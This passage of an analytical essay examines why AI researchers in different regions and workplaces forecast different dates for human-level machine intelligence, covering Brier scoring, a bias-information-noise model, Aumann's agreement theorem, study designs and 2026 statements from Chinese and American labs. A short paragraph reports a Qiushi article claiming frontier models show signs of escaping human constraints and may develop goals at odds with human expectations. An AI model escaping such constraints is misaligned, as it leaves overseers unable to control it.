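Two groups may still give different dates even when anchoring vignettes have shown that they understand the question and use percentages in the same way. Comparing their forecasts for smaller milestones, once those have come due, can help show which group is better informed, but a group may also be more accurate partly because the overall pace of progress happened to match its general outlook.

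Imagine ten milestones, nine of which happen. Group C gave all ten a probability of 80%. Group D gave 60% to the nine that happened and 20% to the one that did not. Their Brier scores are:

- Group C: (9 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.100
- Group D: (9 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.148

Lower scores are better. D, unlike C, singled out the milestone that failed, but it scored worse than C because it expected too little progress overall.

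In a slower year, the same habits would give the opposite result. Suppose C always says 80%, while D says 60% for milestones that will happen and 20% for those that won't.

| Milestones that happen, out of ten | Group C's Brier score | Group D's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.100 |

C scores best only when at least nine of the ten events happen. So when AI progress beats expectations, judging forecasters by accuracy alone favors anyone who said "soon", including people who would have said it in any year.

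### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed a statistical model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) that separates what a group knows from any tendency to forecast too high or too low. They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Over many rounds, the forecasts made after seeing the first toss still average 25%, but they correlate with the outcome, and the model counts this correlation as information.

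Now suppose the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After seeing the first toss, they forecast 60% or 0%, which averages 30%. The extra five points are bias. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the real one. These forecasts are also 50% or 0%, and they average the correct 25%, but their variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

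To extend this to events such as elections or AI milestones, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence that bears on an event, including evidence that nobody has yet. The total is a number, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Across many events, Z* follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ* and variance 1. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total, Z, which also follows a normal curve. Three parameters describe how a group's readings relate to the truth:

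| Parameter | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, μ | Mean of Z minus mean of Z* | Above zero, the group tends to give probabilities that are too high; below zero, too low |
| Information, γ | Covariance of Z with Z* | How far the readings move with the truth, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (omniscience) |
| Noise, δ | Variance of Z minus γ | Variation in the readings that is unrelated to the truth |

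The forecaster then states a probability of Φ(Z ÷ √(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.84) is 80% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. Dividing by √(1 − γ) moves well-informed people's forecasts further from 50%, since less remains unknown to them. The formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them.

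D's forecasts are useful despite their bias, which can be treated as a shift along this scale. If a user knew from earlier rounds how far D leaned and moved each of its forecasts up by 1, its 60% would become about 89% and its 20% about 56%. D's Brier score would fall from 0.148 to 0.042. No uniform shift could bring C's score below 0.090, the score for saying 90% every time, because it would not separate the failed milestone from the others.

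No one can estimate the three parameters from a single event. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that didn't happen may have been biased, noisy or unlucky. Over many events, bias creates a gap between the average forecast and how often the events happen. Information makes forecasts higher for the events that do happen, and noise makes them vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups at once. They start by treating all combinations of parameter values as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to combinations that are more likely to have produced the observed forecasts and outcomes. This lets them calculate, for instance, the probability that one group has more information than the other.

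The researchers applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each comparison between two groups used 87 to 191 questions that both had answered, with forecasts from 30 days before the outcome was known. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The largest contrast was between untrained people working alone and superforecasters working in teams.

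| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the modelled improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 | |

The shares need careful interpretation because the three parameters interact. Extra information barely improves forecasts that are mostly noise, so its apparent contribution depends on whether the analyst removes the noise first. Satopää and colleagues therefore averaged each parameter's contribution over all six orders in which the parameters can be changed. The contributions add up to the improvement that the statistical model predicts, which may differ from the observed improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same method to forecasts by language models and found that the predicted and observed improvements differed by one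 or two percent of the original model's Brier score.

Half of the superforecasters' advantage thus came from being less erratic, and only about a sixth from knowing more. Some of this follows from how they were chosen, since erratic forecasters rarely finish in the top 2%. But a randomized experiment gave a similar result. A short course in probability lowered the noise of people working alone from 0.91 to 0.70 and left their information unchanged at 0.34. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence of consistent judgment on questions that resolve within months, but weaker evidence of special insight into when HLMI will arrive.

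Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to group forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* and found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain a large and repeated gap between the average forecasts of whole regions.

### What the model can and cannot show about AI

For AI, an analyst would need many milestones smaller than HLMI to estimate the parameters. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in each parameter was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05, which is precise enough to detect a difference in information like the one in the table. Ten milestones are far too few. In the example of C and D, only one milestone failed, and someone guessing at random which one would fail had a one in ten chance of being right.

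AI milestones also tend to arrive together. A better training method may bring forward advances in coding, mathematics and translation within the same year. The model treats events as independent, which was a reasonable approximation for a tournament that ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues found that their estimates held up under mild to moderate dependence, but they warn about fields such as macroeconomics, where many outcomes may reflect one underlying process, and AI progress looks like such a field. If the outcomes of 100 milestones had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they would provide about as much information about the usual pace of progress as three independent milestones.

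This is mainly a problem for measuring optimism. On the model's scale, C's constant 80% is 0.84. If nine in ten milestones happen, the base rate is 1.28, so C has a bias of −0.44 and counts as pessimistic. If only five in ten happen, the base rate is 0, and the same attitude gives C a bias of +0.84, which counts as very optimistic. A few years of forecasts can therefore show whether a group expected too much of those years, but not whether it generally expects milestones too early. An analyst would need records from both fast and slow periods to measure that.

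Estimates of information should be less distorted, because they depend on which milestones happen rather than how many. A surge that makes every milestone more likely does not change D's ranking. Comparisons of company staff with outsiders should therefore report discrimination separately from accuracy.

Even with ideal data, the model cannot distinguish position from optimism. An employee who forecasts early dates because the job rewards it and one who has always been hopeful about technology both have a positive bias, so telling them apart requires more information about the forecasters.

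### Can informed people go on disagreeing?

A record of resolved milestones takes years to build. Meanwhile, if people continue to disagree after learning that they disagree, that is a kind of evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

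For example, in the coin game, suppose Ana sees the first toss, Ben sees the second, and both are heads. Each should privately give a 50% chance of two heads. Ana announces her 50%. Ben knows she would have said 0% after tails, so she must have seen heads. Since he saw heads as well, he announces 100%, and Ana then moves to 100% too. Ana and Ben have shared all their evidence by announcing only their forecasts. Averaging their original forecasts would have given 50%.

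In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude that another person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows. For people who meet Aumann's conditions, learning that opinion is enough to remove any disagreement caused by different information.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Besides sharing a prior, both people must update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and each must be sure the other does so. If Ben thought Ana might say 50% out of habit, he would learn much less from her announcement. He also has to know her actual estimate. A researcher in Beijing who has read that North Americans gave an average of 74 years knows something about the group, but hasn't exchanged forecasts with anyone in it.

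Still, the regional gap has been public since 2017, and it appeared again in 2023. If the groups differed only in their information, and everyone knew and trusted everyone else's estimates, the gap should have closed, so at least one of these conditions fails. Many researchers may never have seen the other group's forecasts. People may also start from different priors, for instance about how often new technologies meet expectations, or doubt the other group's reasoning. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation reach different conclusions from the same data, which suggests that unequal information explains at most part of the disagreement. They also cite a tournament in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

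However, forecasters who keep disagreeing may still have different information. Suppose an employee of an AI company says HLMI will arrive in 2030. An outsider can't tell whether this date reflects knowledge of unreleased models or the employee's shares in the company, and so may sensibly move their own forecast only part of the way towards it. The two could therefore keep disagreeing even if the employee's date rested entirely on evidence.

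### Comparing people with different histories

Regression with controls is the simplest design, and the only one that researchers have used repeatedly on the regional gap. It compares people who studied in different places but are similar in other recorded ways. Regressions on the 2016 and 2019 surveys controlled for characteristics such as citations and question framing, and the gap remained. Those characteristics are therefore poor explanations, but the regressions can't show which of the remaining explanations is right, because neither included a measure of what respondents knew or how hopeful they were about technology. A better version would add a quiz on recent AI results and some forecasts about unrelated technologies, such as batteries or cancer drugs. If controlling for quiz scores shrank the regional gap, that would favour information as the explanation, and if controlling for the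 unrelated forecasts shrank it, that would favour optimism.

Controls can also remove part of the difference the analyst is trying to explain. Suppose researchers with Asian degrees are more likely to join companies whose staff expect HLMI soon, and take on their colleagues' views. Comparing people only with others at the same company would then hide this effect, although it is a real reason why the groups differ. It is just as easy to adjust too little. A ten-question quiz measures knowledge crudely, so adjusting for its scores would leave some of the effect of information in the regional coefficient.

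Following people who change country or employer avoids many of these problems, because it compares each person with themselves, which holds schooling and temperament constant. Suppose university researchers who later join an AI company give an average date of 2044 before the move and 2034 two years after it, while similar researchers who stay go from 2046 to 2040. The stayers' forecasts moved six years earlier, so the new job accounts for about four of the movers' ten years. The other two years of the final six-year gap are due to selection, because the movers' forecasts were already two years earlier than their colleagues' before they left.

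The cause of the four-year change is still uncertain, because a new job brings new information, incentives and colleagues. Checking the movers' forecasts against resolved milestones would help. If they also became better at predicting which milestones would happen, they probably learned something. People who later leave the company provide another test, because they keep what they learned but lose at least some of the incentives.

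The main weakness of studying movers is that they choose when to move. Someone who becomes convinced in March that HLMI is close may apply to an AI company in April. A survey from the year before would record the old view, so researchers would wrongly attribute the change to working at the company. Surveying people several times before they move would reveal such cases. The 2019 follow-up to the 2016 survey had only one earlier round and too few replies to support a study of movers.

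A cheaper alternative is to use one survey and compare researchers by both where they were educated and where they work. Suppose that, on average, Asian-educated researchers expect HLMI in 20 years if they work in Asia and 25 years if they work in North America, while North American-educated researchers working in North America expect it in 50 years. Among Asian-educated researchers, working in North America would be associated with timelines 1.25 times as long. Among researchers working in North America, having been educated there would be associated with timelines twice as long. Most of the total ratio of 2.5 would then be linked to education, which would count against local incentives and local evidence as the main causes.

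However, emigrants are not a random sample of the people they studied with. If researchers with later timelines were more likely to leave Asia, the 25 years would reflect who left rather than what they learned after moving. Researchers who studied in North America and now work in Asia would provide a useful check, but there may be very few of them. The 2019 team already has the data for a first attempt.

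### Changing what people know or assume

An experimenter can test for differences in information by giving both groups the same evidence. Which group then changes its forecast matters more than whether the gap between them narrows, although people usually look for the narrowing. Suppose Ana gives a milestone an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and Ben gives it 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Their odds differ by a factor of 16.

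If Ana and Ben began with the same prior and Ana has already seen a strong result that Ben has not, showing it to both should multiply Ben's odds by 16 and leave Ana's unchanged, so that both end up at 80%. If the evidence is instead new to both and multiplies each person's odds by 4, Ana rises from 80% to 94% and Ben from 20% to 50%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 16 because they updated equally from different starting points, but the gap between their probabilities shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44, which could be mistaken for convergence. An experiment of this kind should therefore compare odds and ask participants beforehand what evidence they have already seen.

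The experiment can miss the effect of information if the most important evidence is confidential, because a packet of public papers would then leave the gap in place. It can also overstate that effect if participants move closer together out of politeness, or because they guess what the experimenter hopes to see. To detect this second problem, the experimenter can randomly give some participants an irrelevant packet, or only the other group's forecasts.

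Conditional forecasts show which part of an argument people disagree about. The questioner picks an intermediate step, such as "by 2030, AI can run research projects without human help", and asks how likely it is. The questioner then asks how likely the final event is if that step happens and if it doesn't.

| | Probability of the step | HLMI by 2040 if it happens | HLMI by 2040 if it doesn't | HLMI by 2040 overall |
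|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| University researchers | 20% | 70% | 25% | 34% |

The company staff's overall figure is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. If the university researchers kept their conditional forecasts but accepted the staff's 60% for the step, their overall figure would rise from 34% to 52%, closing 18 of the 26 points between the groups. The groups therefore disagree mostly about the next few years, on which the staff might well have inside evidence, and much of the disagreement should end by 2030. If they had agreed on the step but not on its consequences, waiting would do much less to resolve the disagreement.

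In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design with economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked how likely each scenario was and how the US economy would develop under it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them. This is some evidence against a large effect of position, but only 27 participants came from AI companies, and the study measured forecasts of economic outcomes rather than of the arrival of HLMI.

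A survey by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points to a different source of disagreement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that most of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030. Only 5% of US workers think the same of theirs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar in both groups. So staff and the public seem to disagree about what AI will be able to do rather than about what would follow if it could. These results are compatible with Karger and colleagues' because the two studies covered different people and outcomes. Sacher and colleagues' evidence is also less direct, since a correlation across respondents may not match what any one of them would say if asked to assume rapid automation.

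Conditional questions become unreliable when the condition is hard to imagine. Someone who gives a step a 2% chance has probably never thought through what would follow. People may also make different assumptions about the rest of the scenario, such as whether research agents are cheap or very expensive.

Finally, a survey can ask each group to predict the other's forecasts. This shows whether the groups know they disagree. If researchers in both regions think their own dates are typical, Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect agreement, and publicising the figures may narrow the gap. The predictions may also indicate which group knows more. In the coin game, someone who has seen both tosses can predict exactly what a person who saw only the first will say, but the person who saw only the first has to guess whether the other will say 0% or 100%. Similarly, if company staff predict outsiders'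 forecasts well and outsiders predict theirs badly, the staff may have all the outsiders' evidence plus some of their own.

This test is weak for HLMI because anyone can look up the published surveys. It would work better with new questions about the next six months, asked before either group's answers are public. The test also does little to distinguish position from optimism, since a person can know exactly how far their forecast is from other people's and keep it for either reason.

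Selection and optimism can both apply to the same person, for example when a company attracts people who were already hopeful about AI. Such cases fall under position in the table below.

| Design | If information explains the gap | If position explains it | If optimism explains it | Use on AI forecasts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring many resolved milestones | The earlier group discriminates better | It leans early without discriminating better | The same, in fast and slow periods alike | Epoch AI compared accuracy on questions about 2025 |
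| Regression with controls | Gap shrinks after controlling for knowledge | Gap shrinks after controlling for employer and role | Gap shrinks after controlling for forecasts about other technologies | The 2016 and 2019 surveys, without measures of knowledge or optimism |
| Following movers | Forecasts change after the move, and discrimination improves | Forecasts change without better discrimination, or were already early before the move | Forecasts do not change with the move | The 2019 follow-up was too small |
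| Education against workplace | People resemble their current colleagues, if the evidence is local | People resemble their current colleagues | People resemble those they studied with, if the outlook comes from schooling | The 2019 team collected the data but did not report this comparison |
| Same evidence for both groups | Only the group that lacked it moves | Gap in odds remains | Gap in odds remains | Discussion between experts and superforecasters about AI risks |
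| Conditional forecasts | Groups differ on steps where one has private evidence and agree on what follows | Gap is widest on steps that matter to the employer | One group is early on every step | Karger and colleagues, for economic effects |
| Predicting others' answers | The better-informed group predicts the other well, but not the reverse | Neither group has a clear advantage | Neither group has a clear advantage | The four surveys' regional results do not cover it |

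## What do experts in China, the United States and Europe expect now?

The surveys compared researchers by where they took their first degree, so they can't show whether people now working in Beijing expect HLMI sooner than people working in San Francisco or Berlin. Newer interviews and public statements suggest the order may be the reverse, with the earliest dates coming from California. This evidence is much weaker than a survey. It comes from a few dozen people, many of them quoted because they run companies or institutes, and they mostly forecast different events.

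### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until people are no longer needed. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, and the rest through papers or conference workshops on related subjects. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which the study defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so a researcher at DeepSeek or Alibaba would not have counted as working at one.

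Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The paper quotes only one of them, a professor from China, who said that when they raise the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people don't think it is possible and "think it's years ahead". Thinking it impossible is a different forecast from thinking it years away, and most Weibo users are not AI researchers. The professor may not share this doubt, since they also predicted that companies would try to remove people from AI research once people became the bottleneck.

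The evidence from Europe is more limited. Field and colleagues report similar scepticism in several European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, but the only person they quote on the contrast with Silicon Valley is a PhD student in a related scientific field.

Both of these witnesses are academics, and academics in the study were generally more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies. If most of the Europeans worked at universities and most of the Californians at companies, an apparent difference between places could be a difference between employers. The paper lists participants by type of employer but not by country, so readers can't separate the two. Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative because they have so little data.

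Someone can also doubt an explosion and still expect HLMI early. One company researcher in the study expected AI to take over research gradually, with no single moment when it starts to work. That view is compatible with HLMI by 2035, and someone who believes in an explosion might not expect it to start until 2060.

The interviews and the surveys could both be accurate. Asian-educated researchers who moved abroad could have early timelines while those who stayed have late ones. The 2016 ordering would then hold when researchers are grouped by where they were educated, but not by where they work.

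### Chinese statements during 2026

Chinese laboratory leaders have talked openly about AGI all year. On 10 January, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company also known as Z.ai, hosted a meeting called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said at the meeting that 2026 might be an explosive year for AI in science. He also said that a new paradigm, one that gains more intelligence per unit of investment, would definitely emerge during the year. He hoped his own team would find it but admitted they might not.

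As the year went on, discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI without human help. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on it. In July, Tang wrote to his staff about a "Touch High" plan for AGI research (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). In September, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out a five-stage path to self-improving AI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

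These statements suggest that Chinese researchers do not dismiss the whole idea. They fit the tentative suggestion in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The same post quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". An engineer can work on AI that writes its own training code without expecting runaway self-improvement. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, also stresses the obstacles between AGI and superintelligence.

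On 16 November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November.

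According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The passage also gives no date, which is a more important limitation for a forecaster. A government can start to worry about an event because it now thinks the event is more likely or more harmful, even if it doesn't expect it any sooner.

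### Dates and definitions

Chinese and American experts often mean different things by AGI. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that leading American laboratories expect to reach AGI through software, by automating coding and then AI research. Chinese scientists more often say that human-level intelligence requires contact with the physical world. Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, describes three stages: language models interacting with people, then AI agents acting in virtual environments, and finally robots acting in physical ones. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a loop in which a system predicts what will happen in the world, acts, and learns from the result.

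Such a loop takes longer to close than a software-only one, because robots can't practise a task as fast as a program can run its tests. Qian therefore expects the Chinese path to take far longer than the months that many American executives predict. But the two sides may be predicting different achievements. HLMI includes physical work, so it is closer to the Chinese idea of AGI than to automated coding. An American who expects AI to automate AI research in 2028 and a Chinese scientist who expects capable robots in 2045 might give the same date for HLMI in a survey.

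Views differ within each country. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in China, thinks that embodied AI is crucial but that large models will remain the foundation. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots. Google DeepMind is building world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

The table shows how little the dated statements have in common.

| Speaker | Date or probability given | What is supposed to happen |
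|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (US), January 2026 | Within 6 to 12 months | AI can do most or all of what software engineers do now |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (US) | 2028, as a target | Fully automated AI builds the next generation of itself |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (China) | 2026 | World models emerge as the main route to AGI |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu (China), January 2026 | 2026 | A more efficient paradigm for AI emerges |
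| Lin Junyang, Alibaba (China), January 2026 | 20% within 3 to 5 years | The world's leading AI company is Chinese |

The two American statements concern software and research, the next two concern methods, and the last concerns which country leads. None of the five is a forecast of HLMI, so they can't be ranked from early to late, and averaging them by country would be meaningless.

The table has no row for Europe because Field and colleagues report their European participants' doubts but no dates, and the published regional result of the 2023 survey doesn't give a separate European date either.

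Amodei and Altman do not represent American experts in general. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform strong professionals across non-physical work, although that milestone is much broader than software engineering. Comparing Amodei with a sceptical professor in Beijing would show more about how chief executives differ from professors than about how the United States differs from China.

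### When, and who gets there first

At AGI-Next, the moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin) answered 20% and added that even this was "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". They disagreed about China's competitive position, but the moderator didn't ask either of them when transformative AI would arrive, so Lin's 20% is not a pessimistic timeline.

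We can't infer from Lin's 20% answer on the panel when he expects HLMI, because the answer is compatible with very different timelines. Suppose 20% is also the chance he gives a Chinese company of reaching HLMI first, however soon that happens. If he gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, he should give a 2% chance that a Chinese company reaches it first by then. If he gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2031, he should give 16%.

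Tang Jie's remarks show that one person can be optimistic about the speed of AI and cautious about their own country's place in it. He said in the same talk that the gap with American models might still be widening, because most American models are closed and Chinese successes with open models make the comparison look better for China than it is. Yet he was sure that an important advance would come within the year.

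### Can a national lag justify a later date?

Researchers in a country that trails in AI might expect HLMI later because the AI around them is worse. This would explain much of the disagreement only if the lag were large and researchers based their forecasts on local systems.

Observers disagree about the size of the Chinese lag. In the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) ("From technological change to global governance"), Zhou Li argues that the gap is still narrowing. Zhou's evidence includes Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Tang's seemingly contrary view dates from six months before that release, and his point was that open models are a poor guide to what American companies have. The ranking also leaves out unreleased models and doesn't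 measure time, so fourth place could mean two months behind or a year behind.

Suppose the best American models need 100 more points on some scale of ability to reach HLMI and gain 10 points a year, so HLMI is 10 years away. Chinese models are a year behind and improve at the same rate. A researcher in Shanghai who sees only Chinese models will expect HLMI in 11 years. That error of one year is far less than the 44-year gap between Asian and North American forecasts in 2016.

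A widening gap could distort the forecast more. If the Chinese models gained only 8 points a year, the same researcher would expect HLMI in about 14 years. But that would be a forecast of the first Chinese HLMI, while the survey question is about the first anywhere. A researcher who followed American progress would again expect HLMI in 10 years. Chinese researchers can read about American models, although trying them may be harder. Yao remarked at AGI-Next that Claude might not be accessible in China.

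The lag also can't explain the survey results. If Chinese models trail American ones, researchers in China should give later dates than Americans, but surveys since 2016 have found that researchers educated in Asia give earlier dates than those educated in North America. A lag could help to explain the scepticism that Field and colleagues heard about.

#### Chips

China's shortage of advanced chips is more severe than its lag in models. Lin estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American companies use much of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while his own team uses most of its computing power to meet existing commitments.

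A chip shortage in one country can delay a worldwide milestone by removing some of the people who might have reached it. In a hypothetical example, each year brings a 10% chance of HLMI if no one has reached it yet, with 8 percentage points from American companies and 2 from Chinese ones. The chance that HLMI has arrived then passes 50% after about 6.6 years. If the shortage halved the Chinese contribution, this would take 7.3 years, and if it ended Chinese research entirely, it would take 8.3. Losing every Chinese laboratory would thus lengthen the wait by about a quarter, whereas the North American forecast in 2016 was about two and a half times as long as the Asian one. The delay also creates no gap between American and Chinese forecasts, because researchers in both countries who know about the shortage should add the same amount of time.

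Chips could also matter as evidence about what drives progress. If Kimi K3 came close to the leading models with a fraction of the computing power, progress may need less computing power than people think, and HLMI may be nearer. That would give researchers in China a reason to forecast earlier dates. The inference is weak, however, because copying existing methods is easier than finding new ones and may depend less on computing power. Yao said that Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but that fewer people will take on problems that may have no solution, such as continual learning.

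Qian suggests another link between the chip shortage and forecasts. Companies short of chips have an incentive to favour theories in which chips are not decisive, and China has many robots and factories. She makes the same point about the United States, which has plenty of chips and less manufacturing. If she is right, the shortage changes forecasts by making some theories more attractive, without adding evidence for them. This can't fully explain the interest in embodied AI, since Zhang Bo was working on it in the 1980s, long before the shortage. But it could explain why his view has become popular among companies.

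#### Applications

A focus on applications has even less bearing on when HLMI arrives. Several prominent Chinese figures say China should concentrate on applying AI. They include Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress to industry constraints and government policy. If companies in Shenzhen build factory software instead of larger models, the first HLMI may be less likely to be Chinese, but a company in California can still build it just as soon.

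Applications matter much more to forecasts of economic transformation. Zhou puts the share of EU companies using AI at 13%, well below the shares in the United States and China. An expert in Paris could reasonably expect AI to transform the French economy later than the American one and still agree with a colleague in San Francisco about when HLMI will be invented.

Working with applications might also teach people something general about AI's limits. In ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts that heavy spending on AI has raised productivity much outside the technology sector. Jiang also argues that current models can do only work that someone can spell out, citing Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people can do many things they can't explain. If Jiang is right, forecasters everywhere have a reason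 to expect transformative AI later. But researchers in Boston and Beijing can both examine how AI performs at work people can't explain, so this evidence would separate their forecasts only until both groups had examined it.

### Whose views reach the public

All these statements come from people whom someone chose to quote. Journalists and translators look for founders, prize-winners and surprising remarks, and few would print an interview with a researcher who says only that HLMI is 60 years off. Executives also have reasons to sound ambitious. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Qian replies that similar ideas recur among founders, academics and state-linked scientists, which suggests more than coordinated messaging. This weakens the claim that Zhang was simply selling shares. It is less persuasive about AGI in general because, as Qian also notes,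 academics and state-backed laboratories present AGI research as a way to meet the government's economic goals, so they too benefit from sounding hopeful.

Use of the term "AGI" in China is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and treats AGI in that setting as only a business buzzword. The Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". When the Chinese government used it in 2017, readers could safely take it in that weaker sense. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions it separately from general-purpose large models, which suggests that the government now means AGI.

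Specialists disagree about how to read China's official policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants both widespread use and frontier breakthroughs, so calling its policy "application-first" is a mistake. Qian calls the government curious about AGI but not yet convinced. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Sheehan says that American discussions treat each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas China's political leaders do not start from the assumption that it is close. In the same article, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says he thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe, and calls himself an outlier for this view. The two views do not directly conflict, since Sheehan was describing political leaders and Chorzempa was describing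 companies.

Counting references to AGI can also miss companies that already use AI to write much of their code. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code, but it did not mention recursive self-improvement.

Political pressure can change what people say, but not always in the same direction. Lin called the question about China's chances "dangerous" and explained that speakers at such an event are not supposed to pour cold water on things, so his 20% may be higher than his private estimate. At times, the pressure has been to reassure people about the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that in September China rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering", and describes social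 disorder as Beijing's more immediate worry. Two months later, *Qiushi* itself warned about human survival. The subject was already open to public discussion in January, when *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, an AI safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Private remarks offer a partial check on public statements. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI, and Tang's July letter was meant for his employees. Neither source shows a founder who is more sceptical in private than in public, but an ambitious founder also has reasons to impress investors and employees.

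Censorship is harder to allow for, because people who stay silent leave no statements to study. An anonymous survey could help by asking researchers the same HLMI question in Chinese, English and other languages, specifying "anywhere in the world", and recording where they work and where they studied. If it also asked a randomly chosen half to answer under their own names, the difference between the two halves in each country would show how far public statements differ from private forecasts.

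## Do people inside leading AI companies know more?

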